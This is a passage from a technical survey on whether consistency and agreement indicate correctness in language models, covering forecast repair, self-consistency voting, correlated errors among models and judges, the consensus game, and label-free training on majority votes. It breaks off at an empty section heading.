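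Weighting analysts by coherence gave slightly less accurate results than weighting them equally in a study of 50 British intelligence analysts. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, asked the analysts which of four tribes a prisoner in a made-up scenario belonged to. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 154% in one group and 177% in another group trained in a standard technique for weighing hypotheses. They measured accuracy against a calculation with Bayes' rule. Repairing the probabilities cut the average error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15, and then averaging all 50 analysts brought it down to 0.09.

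The same study shows why a large gain from repair is weak evidence of knowledge. Mandel and colleagues also generated random probabilities, and repair cut the error of these random probabilities by about 36%, from 0.33 to 0.21. In both the analysts' answers and the random numbers, repair corrected sets of four probabilities that added up to far too much.

### ArbitrageForecaster

The simplest way to repair a language model's forecasts is to ask the model to be consistent. Fluri and colleagues tried prompts that targeted one consistency check, but these did not help with the others.

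Paleka and colleagues automated the repair in a system called ArbitrageForecaster. To answer a question, it

1. writes related questions, such as the opposite or a paraphrase;
2. gets a forecast for each of them from an ordinary language model;
3. finds the coherent forecasts that a trader would use to make the largest guaranteed profit;
4. returns the adjusted forecast for the original question and discards the rest.

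The system's answers can still be inconsistent with each other. Suppose the underlying model gives a question a 50% chance, a paraphrase of it 60%, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 70%. When asked the first question, the system averages the first two forecasts and answers about 55%. When asked the second, it averages the last two and answers about 65%. Applying the system to its own output narrows such gaps, but each additional layer at least doubles the number of forecasts the underlying model must make.

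The experiments ran the system on GPT-4o mini, with up to four layers. The system became more consistent on the checks it was built to satisfy, improving most on opposite questions, less on paraphrases and least on the expected-evidence check. When it repaired opposites and paraphrases together, it improved on both. The system did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

This does not contradict the theorem. The theorem guarantees a lower total error over all the related questions, but ArbitrageForecaster keeps the answer to only one of them. Any average gain on that question would also be small, as in the example of 0.5 and 0.6, and so hard to detect.

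Paleka and colleagues suggested training a model to minimize their inconsistency scores instead of correcting its answers afterwards, but said it was unclear whether this would improve its forecasts. In 2025, Lee and colleagues also proposed consistency rewards for training forecasters.

### Reconciling forecasts by reading their reasoning

Yuan and colleagues argue that projection fails because it doesn't account for why the forecasts differ. In their election example, one forecast might be based on party politics and the other on the economy. A system that read the reasoning behind both could decide which forecast to change.

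The initial forecasts came from GPT-5.1, using a web search restricted to sources published before each question's release date. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the opposite question and a chain of narrower and broader events. For some questions, it also wrote a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. Each group, including the original question, had about seven questions on average, and GPT-5.1 forecast each one separately. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read all the questions, forecasts and reasoning in the group and produced new probabilities.

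Yuan and colleagues trained the smaller model on ForecastBench questions whose outcomes were already known. The training gave about equal weight to accuracy on the original questions, consistency within each group, and closeness to GPT-5.1's forecasts. The test used 1,587 later questions, 243 of them from prediction markets and the rest from sources such as economic databases. Each kind counted for half of the overall result.

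The new forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1375, 9.3% better than the original forecasts' 0.1517. The table compares this result with other methods and with versions of the system that lacked one part. Every figure in the table is a change from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Errors in probabilities that should add up to 1 | Errors in the order of nested events |
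|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| No access to GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

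Projection improved accuracy by only 2.8%, which is the best estimate here of how much coherence alone helps. When GPT-5.1 received the rules and its own earlier forecasts, it made the forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate. The theorem does not rule out this loss of accuracy, because GPT-5.1 could choose coherent forecasts far from the originals.

Most of the full system's gain in accuracy seems to come from training on known outcomes and from the reasoning. Without the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%. Removing the reward for consistency, or replacing the related questions with ten attempts at the same one, made no statistically significant difference to accuracy, but both changes made the forecasts less consistent. The full system was not significantly more accurate than a plain average of ten forecasts either (p = 0.21). Its clear advantage is that its forecasts are both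 accurate and consistent.

The plain average also cut the errors on pairs of opposite questions by 76%, although averaging doesn't involve comparing the two questions. Much of the inconsistency was therefore random variation between attempts. This kind of error is the easiest to repair, and a forecaster can reduce it without applying any logical rules.

The phrasing of a question also affected accuracy. GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.176 on the opposite questions and 0.152 on the originals, although each pair concerned the same event. Projection treats the two forecasts as equally reliable, so it pulls the better one towards the worse one. The system trained on outcomes cut the error on the opposite questions by 20%.

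### Repairing answers about facts

Answers to factual questions are either true or false, so repairing an inconsistent set of them usually means reversing some. Programs that do this treat it as a weighted satisfiability problem. They weight each answer by the model's confidence in it, then look for a set of answers that satisfies the logical rules while keeping the total weight of the reversed answers as small as possible.

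Suppose two models assign the probabilities below to three statements about whales. The rules are that no animal is both a mammal and a fish, and that all mammals have lungs.

| Statement | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whales are mammals | 90% | 60% |
| Whales are fish | 60% | 90% |
| Whales have lungs | 40% | 40% |

If we read any probability above 50% as "true", both models' answers imply that whales are mammals and fish and have no lungs, which breaks both rules. To repair Model 1, the program multiplies the probabilities of the answers in each permitted combination. "Mammals, not fish, with lungs" scores highest, at 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, followed by "fish, not mammals, without lungs", at 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The program picks the first combination, which corrects the model's answers about fish and lungs.

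For Model 2, the correct combination scores 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.024, while "fish, not mammals, without lungs" scores 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.216. The program therefore reverses the model's one correct answer, leaving three answers that are consistent with each other but all wrong.

Projection is safer because it does not force a choice between true and false. It would change Model 2's probabilities to 35%, 65% and 40%, which lowers the total squared error from 1.33 to about 1.21. The model would still answer that whales are fish, but less confidently. The theorem's guarantee does not apply to choosing one combination outright, and the success of that method depends on whether the model's most confident answers are right.

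Three systems from 2021 and 2022 used this approach and differed mainly in where the rules came from. BeliefBank stored a model's answers along with rules supplied in advance, reversed the answers that clashed most with the others, and gave the model related answers as context for new questions. ConCoRD had a model propose several answers to each question and used a second model to judge which answers supported or contradicted each other. It raised one visual question-answering model's accuracy by 5 percentage points. Maieutic prompting had a model explain why a statement might be true and why it might be false, then explain those explanations, and looked for the most consistent set of judgments. It was up to 20% more accurate than other prompting methods.

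ConCoRD and maieutic prompting relied on models to identify the logical relations, so they could also enforce a relation that doesn't hold. To check for this problem in their own system, Yuan and colleagues had a model vet the groups of related questions, then reviewed 150 of the approved groups by hand. They found no mistakes, which suggests with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of the approved groups were faulty.

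### Training with logical rules

A rule can also shape a model during training, through a penalty for breaking it. Xu and colleagues introduced one such penalty, semantic loss, in 2018. It treats a model's answers as independent and calculates the probability that they obey the rules:

semantic loss = −log (total probability of all permitted combinations).

For Model 1, the probabilities of the permitted combinations add up to 0.244, so the loss is about 1.41. Calculating the loss requires no labels, and Xu and colleagues applied it to unlabelled images, using the rule that each image belongs to exactly one category. In 2019, Li and colleagues used similar penalties to teach models rules about pairs of sentences, for example that if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first.

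Semantic loss rewards certainty as well as consistency. If a model gives a statement and its opposite 50% each, the two answers are consistent, but the loss is 0.69. At 90% and 10% the loss falls to 0.20, and it reaches zero only when the model is certain. This makes sense for classifying an image, which has a definite answer, but it would be harmful for forecasting a coin toss.

The consistency penalty that Yuan and colleagues used avoids this. For forecasts p and q of opposite events, the penalty is (p + q − 1)², which is zero at 50% and 50% as well as at 90% and 10%. For nested events, it applies only when the narrower event gets the higher probability.

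Neither penalty indicates which answer to change. If a model classifies whales as mammals without lungs, it can satisfy the rule that mammals have lungs either by learning that whales have lungs or by learning, wrongly, that they are not mammals. Xu and colleagues also trained on labelled images, and Yuan and colleagues also rewarded accuracy on known outcomes. Without such labels or outcomes, training does not favour the true repair over the false one unless the true repair happens to fit the model's other answers better.

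## Agreement among samples and among models as a sign of correctness

People who treat consistency as evidence of correctness also claim that if a model answers the same question many times, or several models each answer it once, the most common answer is the most likely to be right.

### Voting among a model's own answers

The best-known method comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had a model reason step by step through the same question up to 40 times, with some randomness in its choice of words so that its attempts could differ. They then took the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning.

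Wang and colleagues reason that a hard problem usually has several routes to its one correct answer, while mistaken solutions tend to reach different answers. One of their problems asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The model's single most probable solution left out the second stop and answered 40. Two of the sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45.

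Taking the most common answer among 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Five or ten samples brought most of the gain. Answers that more samples agreed on were also more often right, so Wang and colleagues proposed the share of samples that agree as a measure of the model's confidence. Other researchers have since used this share as a training reward.

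### Condorcet's theorem

The mathematical argument for voting is much older. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group that decides a yes-or-no question by majority. If an odd number N of voters each have a probability p of being right, and they err independently, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ (N choose k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above N/2.

If five voters are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, exactly three are right with a probability of 30.9%, four with 36.0% and all five with 16.8%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 21 such voters, the majority is right about 97% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right about 32% of the time, and adding voters lowers that further.

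Voting among samples can work at lower accuracy when a question has many possible answers. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and its errors are spread over six wrong answers at 10% each. In 40 samples, the correct answer would get about 16 votes and each wrong answer about four. If all the errors fall on one wrong answer, that answer gets about 24 votes and wins.

The independence condition is harder to meet. Suppose a model gets 70% of its answers right overall, but is right 90% of the time on three-quarters of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest. A majority vote over five samples is right on 99% of the first group and 1% of the second, or about 75% overall, compared with 84% if errors were independent. More samples cannot raise this above 75%, because the model's most common answer is wrong on a quarter of the questions.

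*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth. If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of ρ, then

effective voters = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

In the example above, ρ is about 0.57. In the paper, ρ ranged from 0.53 to 0.97 for repeated samples from one model. Even at 0.53, 40 samples are equivalent to fewer than two independent voters.

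### How well vote share predicts correctness

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the largest test of vote share as a confidence score. It analyses 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected by asking OpenAI models each question 50 times. The questions came from AIME, an American maths competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Vote share and correctness were positively correlated in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

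The table shows some of the GPQA results, with one row from a smaller check on Anthropic's models that used ten samples per question.

| Model | Majority answer correct | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |
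| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 88% | 36% |

GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other more than its smaller version's did, but its answers were no more accurate. Automatically accepting its answers at 80% agreement would have let through almost as many wrong ones as right ones.

Some of this agreement had nothing to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content as before on only 35% of them, and both models tested this way avoided option D. Ding also suspects that a few GPQA questions have faulty answer keys, which would make some confident, correct answers look wrong.

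Vote share was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. A rule that stopped once the answers agreed needed 60% fewer samples without making more mistakes. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that, for a model that runs on users' own devices, agreement among five samples was the only low-compute signal that reliably separated right answers from wrong ones on both factual questions and maths problems.

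Training a model to reason at length might be expected to make voting more reliable, since Wang and colleagues' argument depends on varied reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this on two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the model's weights. The measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. If a model gives n wrong answers to a problem and nₐ of them are the answer a, that chance is

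C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, C rose from 30% to 49% on a maths test and from 61% to 74% on GPQA. A model that reasons makes fewer mistakes but is more likely to repeat the ones it makes, and a vote cannot remove those.

Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight samples were right, from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so on the maths test, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors whether or not the models reasoned. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers a model seemed surer of, but in 280 combinations of method, model and test, this was never significantly better than counting votes equally.

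Wrong answers that a model gives every time are the hardest to catch. According to *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), they stay as common or become more common as models grow, and four standard error-detection methods handle them poorly. A detector that used a second model did better.

### When a model rejects its own answer

A model can also disagree with itself by giving an answer and then judging it wrong. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8" with 15 but called "7+8=15" false. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) measured how common this is.

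A model that labels every answer correct would pass a simple version of the test. For arithmetic, Li and colleagues therefore asked the model for one correct and one incorrect answer, then checked whether it could identify which was which. In other tasks they shuffled the answer options. Guessing would give about 50% consistency. GPT-3.5 was consistent 79% of the time, GPT-4 76%, and the open model Alpaca-30B 60%. GPT-4 was consistent on 95% of factual questions but only 76% of simple additions and subtractions.

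Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca on only the pairs in which its answer and judgment agreed. Its consistency rose to 93%, and both its answers and its judgments became more accurate without any labels.

A model can give consistent answers about a concept and still be wrong about it. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared models' consistency with their vulnerability to a set of known medical mistakes. Among models with similar scores on medical tests, the more consistent ones were more vulnerable. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict whether the model would make mistakes about it.

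### The consensus game

When a model's answers and its judgments conflict, one needs a rule for settling the matter. Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Consensus Game*, turned the conflict into a cooperative game between two players, a generator and a discriminator, which are the same language model used in two ways. For a question such as where Barack Obama was born, a round goes as follows:

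1. A fair coin toss determines whether the signal is "correct" or "incorrect". Only the generator sees it.
2. The generator picks an answer from a fixed list, such as Honolulu, Chicago and Nairobi. It is supposed to pick a right answer if the signal is "correct" and a wrong one otherwise.
3. The discriminator sees the answer and guesses the signal.
4. Both players score 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

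Write v for the signal, y for the answer, π_G(y | v) for the generator's probability of choosing y, and π_D(v | y) for the discriminator's probability of guessing v. The expected score of both players is

u = ½ Σᵥ Σ_y π_G(y | v) π_D(v | y).

The two players do well if they agree on which answers stand for "correct". The usual solution in game theory is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on alone. But the score depends only on agreement, so the players can get a perfect 1 by agreeing that "Nairobi" means correct and "Honolulu" means incorrect, whether or not that is true.

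Jacob and colleagues therefore penalised each player for moving away from the model's original behaviour, which comes from the model's own probabilities. For the generator, these are its probabilities for each answer after the prompt "Answer:" and after "Incorrect Answer:". The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

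An algorithm then searches for an equilibrium by having the players adjust to each other 5,000 times. Let Q be half the average probability that the discriminator has so far given to signal v on seeing answer y. After round t, the generator's new probabilities are proportional to

exp{ (Q + λ log π_G¹(y | v)) / (1/(ηt) + λ) },

where π_G¹ is its original strategy and η is a learning rate. The discriminator updates in the same way. The term 1/(ηt) shrinks as the rounds go by, so once the players have settled, the generator's probability for an answer is its original probability times exp(π_D(v | y)/2λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The model itself does not change, and each round takes about 40 microseconds.

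Suppose the list contains only Honolulu and Chicago. When asked for a correct answer, the model gives Honolulu 40% and Chicago 60%, and when asked for an incorrect one, it gives each 50%. As the discriminator, it rates Honolulu 80% likely to be correct and Chicago 30%. Because the discriminator's initial preference for Honolulu is stronger than the generator's for Chicago, both end up favoring Honolulu. With λ and η at 0.1, the values used in the experiments, the generator chooses Honolulu about 99% of the time when the signal is "correct", and the discriminator rates Honolulu almost certain to be correct.

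The penalty is weak at this setting, since the discriminator's approval can multiply an answer's probability by up to e⁵, or about 148. Even with the penalty, agreeing on Chicago would also be an equilibrium. The players agree on Honolulu because the search starts from the model's own probabilities, which on balance favour Honolulu. If they had favoured Chicago, the game would have made the model more confident in a wrong answer.

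The table gives the percentage of correct answers for LLaMA-13B, a small open model. The third column of results uses only the generator's starting strategy, which already compares the prompts for correct and incorrect answers.

| Test | Most probable answer | Answer the model judges best | Generator before the game | Discriminator after the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 41.7 | 41.9 | 41.7 | 45.1 |
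| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 51.9 | 48.5 | 59.3 | 61.4 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 47.9 | 55.1 | 58.9 | 62.8 |
| HHH (helpful, honest, harmless) | 60.2 | 69.2 | 57.9 | 61.1 |

The game helped on the first three tests, though on school science and reading comprehension most of the gain over the usual method was already present before the game started. On HHH, the game did worse than asking the model to judge. On GSM8K, Jacob and colleagues combined the game with voting over 20 sampled solutions and scored 23.0%, compared with 22.5% for voting alone, a difference within the variation between runs.

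Jacob Andreas, who worked on the game, later co-wrote *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), which argues that many separate techniques for making models more robust or factual are special cases of optimising for consistency, and that developers should pursue consistency in general.

### Agreement between different models

When repeated samples share one model's misconceptions, asking other models can help. Two models may agree because both know the answer or because both learned the same mistake, so their agreement is stronger evidence of correctness when their errors have less in common. Philosophers study the same problem using formal models of witnesses whose reports match.

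Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used published answers from two leaderboards, one with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, the other with 349 models and about 12,000 questions. On the first, when both models were wrong, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the second, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

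Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. This distorts grading, because a model judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

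Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two good models will often agree simply because both are right. Their measure, CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as these two. For two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 65%. If they agree 80% of the time, κ is about 0.42, compared with 0 for independent models.

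Nine judges scored 39 models and gave higher scores to those more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. The link was weaker but still significant after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with their accuracy.

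Faulty answer keys could account for part of this trend. When a key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer count as sharing a mistake, and such questions make up a growing share of the apparent errors as models improve. In the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, faults in the test caused nearly all the failures examined.

AI evaluations often use panels of models as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the formula above, the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number to five. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only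 if the analyst ignored the shared errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on how one sentence relates to another. Together they were worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes, and their majority vote was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been if the judges had been independent.

### Whether models' errors are converging

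A link between models' accuracy and their similarity would not show that models are becoming more alike over time, because accuracy and release date are different things. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to make open choices, such as naming a language. Newer models from the six main developers gave more conventional answers, but the trend lost statistical significance when small models were separated from flagships. The questions also have no wrong answers, so the result concerns conformity rather than shared error.

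*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) used language models to measure properties of company documents. An OpenAI model's measurements correlated with a Google model's at 0.91, and those of their September 2026 successors correlated at 0.92. On a measure that has a known formula, the newer models agreed partly because both calculated it more correctly.

Correlated errors are more concerning in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. The human figures come from different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

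### Making voters more different

Developers can choose models whose errors are less correlated to vote on an answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested a panel of four models from different companies. Each model solved a problem once, without seeing the others' work, and the panel's answer was the most common one. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples of one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. On 30 AIME problems, the panel got 70% right, compared with 43% for a vote over 32 samples from a single model.

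Four models with a correlation of 0.47 are still worth only about 1.7 independent voters, which limits the panel. Liu calls this limit the shared-error floor, meaning how often the whole panel agrees on the same wrong answer. This never happened on AIME, but it did on 3% of GPQA questions and 14% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with up to ten options. The unanimous mistakes on GPQA came from habits the models shared, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit. Unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on a standard maths test but only 77% on GPQA. Agreement between models is therefore good evidence of correctness in maths but much weaker evidence in science.

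A panel can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting does not show which one. Liu accepts that a strong model can beat a panel of unequal ones, but replies that without labels nobody knows which model is the strong one.

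Varying a single model's inputs can make its errors less correlated. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model to classify speakers at city council meetings in three ways, with different examples or a different stretch of the recording each time. The three versions were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. Three independent voters with those accuracies would have reached about 94%, so varying the inputs achieved only a small part of the gain possible with independent errors.

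Agreement should be a better sign of correctness when it comes from different kinds of methods. The compiler testers described earlier relied on this when they compared programs written by separate teams. There is less evidence for language models, because most panels consist of models trained in similar ways on overlapping text.

Measuring how different the voters are requires an answer key. Hossain and colleagues advise choosing the voting method on trusted examples before using it on new data, but for a superhuman model there may be no trusted examples of comparable difficulty. In that case, correlations can be measured only on easier questions, and Liu's results show that they can change from one subject to another.

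## Training a model on its own agreement or confidence

Voting uses a model's agreement with itself to choose an answer. Training can also reward each solution for matching the model's other solutions, or for the model's confidence when writing it. This is the simplest version of the third view, that coherence can replace human labels. Older methods also learned from unlabelled examples, but they started with some true labels.

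### Learning from a few labels

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small set of labelled examples and a much larger unlabelled set. *DoubleMatch* (2022) traces this research back to the 1960s. In 1998 Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell proposed co-training for examples that have two separate descriptions. A web page, for instance, can be described by its own words and by the words in the links that point to it. Two classifiers, one for each description, first learn from a few labelled pages. Each then labels the unlabelled pages it is most confident about, and the other classifier trains on those pages.

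Under co-training's two-view condition, each description of a page must be enough on its own to determine the right label, and the two descriptions must be independent among pages with the same label. If the links to a page identify it as a course page, the page's own text is then like a random sample of course-page text, and the text classifier can learn something new from it. If the two descriptions share a misleading feature, both classifiers can make the same mistake, and neither will correct it.

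Entropy minimization needs only one description. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible answers:

H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c, summed over every class c.

A classifier that gives a photo a 50% chance of showing a cat and a 50% chance of showing a dog has an entropy of 0.69. At 90% and 10% the entropy is 0.33, and at complete certainty it is zero. Training that lowers entropy on unlabelled photos makes the classifier more confident in whichever answer it already rates as more likely. Pseudo-labeling has a similar effect because it trains the model on its own predictions as if they were correct labels. Consistency regularization trains the model to give the same output for altered versions of the same input.

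*FixMatch* (2020) combines the last two ideas. For each unlabelled image, the algorithm

1. makes a weakly altered copy, for example by flipping the image, and gets the model's probabilities for it;
2. takes the most probable class as the pseudo-label if its probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise skips the image;
3. makes a strongly altered copy, for example with distorted colours, and trains the model to give it the same label.

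Let qᵢ be the model's probabilities for the weakly altered copy of image i, pᵢ its probabilities for the strongly altered copy, ŷᵢ the most probable class under qᵢ, and τ the threshold. The loss on a batch of B unlabelled images is

(1/B) Σᵢ 1[max qᵢ ≥ τ] × (−log pᵢ(ŷᵢ)).

Suppose the threshold is 95%. If the model gives the weakly altered copy a 97% chance of being a cat and the strongly altered copy 60%, the loss is −log 0.6, or about 0.51, and training raises the 60%. If the weakly altered copy had received only 80%, the image would add nothing to the loss. *Boosting Semi-Supervised Learning by Exploiting All Unlabeled Data* (2023) describes the trade-off, in which a high threshold makes the pseudo-labels more accurate but discards many images.

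These methods assume that inputs of one class lie close together, with few examples in the gaps between classes. *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (2025) explains that lowering entropy moves the boundary between classes to places where examples are sparse. This improves a classifier of cats and dogs if the gap lies between the two animals, but if the widest gap lies between photos taken by day and by night, the classifier can become more confident in the wrong division.

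FixMatch also trains on labelled images in every batch, and the labels connect each cluster to its name. Without them, the model can still sort images into groups, but only its earlier training can determine which group is "cat".

Even with image classifiers, it is not obvious why lowering entropy helps. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) reports that the method remained effective without the images that the model already classified correctly, although researchers would expect those images to provide most of the benefit.

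### Rewarding the most common answer

The newer methods for language models drop the labelled examples and rely on what the model learned in pretraining. Many of them use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model writes a group of solutions to the same problem and a program gives each a reward r. The algorithm then calculates

advantage of solution i = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

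Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The reward is usually 1 if the final answer matches an answer key and 0 if it doesn't, a setup called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The label-free versions replace this reward and change little else.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, used the majority vote:

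rᵢ = 1 if answer i is the most common answer in the group, and 0 otherwise.

Each model trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers. The model wrote 64 solutions to each question for the vote, and the algorithm trained on 32 of them. The vote was repeated as the model changed, so the pseudo-labels could improve during training.

If five of the eight solutions in an update end in 12 and three end in 15, the average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each solution ending in 12 then has an advantage of +0.77, and each ending in 15 has −1.29. If 12 is right, an answer key would produce the same update. If 15 is right, the key would give the same numbers with opposite signs, so training shifts the probability of every solution in the wrong direction. Training also acts on the whole solution, so it reinforces the faulty steps that led to 12 along with the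 answer itself.

The next group of answers will probably contain more 12s, so the same mistake is more likely to win again. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular wrong answer is rewarded and gains a larger share of the vote. It proposes verifying the answers with tools, which provide evidence from outside the model.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two sources of error. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or a small group of samples may miss that answer. Taking more samples makes the second error rarer but cannot correct the first.

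Zuo and colleagues argue that a wrong pseudo-label does less harm than one might expect. On AIME, the majority answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, was initially right on only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. When the majority answer was wrong, most wrong solutions gave a different answer, so they still correctly received a reward of 0. They call this a "lucky hit".

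The 92% overstates how useful the rewards are. Suppose two of eight solutions end in 12, the other six have six different answers, and all eight are wrong. Six of the eight rewards are correct, but the two solutions ending in 12 have an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, so the update reinforces only a wrong answer. The useful training has to come from questions where the majority is right, or where the wrong solutions have features worth reinforcing.

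The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training. AMC is an easier American competition than AIME, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
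| Qwen3-8B, reasoning switched off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains on GPQA were much smaller. Its questions have only four options, so wrong solutions often share an answer and are more likely to be rewarded when the majority vote is wrong. These models also had less knowledge of the science, and training on their own votes could not add it.

On AMC, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, ended with an average accuracy more than 20 points above its 16-sample majority vote before training. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the method does more than teach a model to imitate its initial vote. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B came close to the accuracy it reached when they trained it on the test questions with correct answers.

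Most later work has adjusted the reward. *TTVS* (2026) keeps the majority vote unchanged, while *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the vote discards every minority answer, including correct ones.

An earlier method, by Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, trains on pairs of solutions instead of individual rewards. The model answers a question k times, and training teaches it to prefer a solution whose answer got many votes, V⁺, to one whose answer got few, V⁻. The weight of each pair is

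w = (V⁺ − V⁻) / k.

In the example above, the model would learn to prefer a solution ending in 12 to one ending in 15, with a weight of (5 − 3)/8 = 0.25. The weight falls to zero at a tie, so the model learns less from questions on which its answers are divided. The winning answer's share of the vote rose with each round of training. Prasad and colleagues suspect three causes: the models became more accurate, their answers became less varied, and training taught them to give the majority's answer on the first attempt. Only the first would mean that the models know more, so a rising vote share alone is weak evidence that they do.

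### Rewarding confidence

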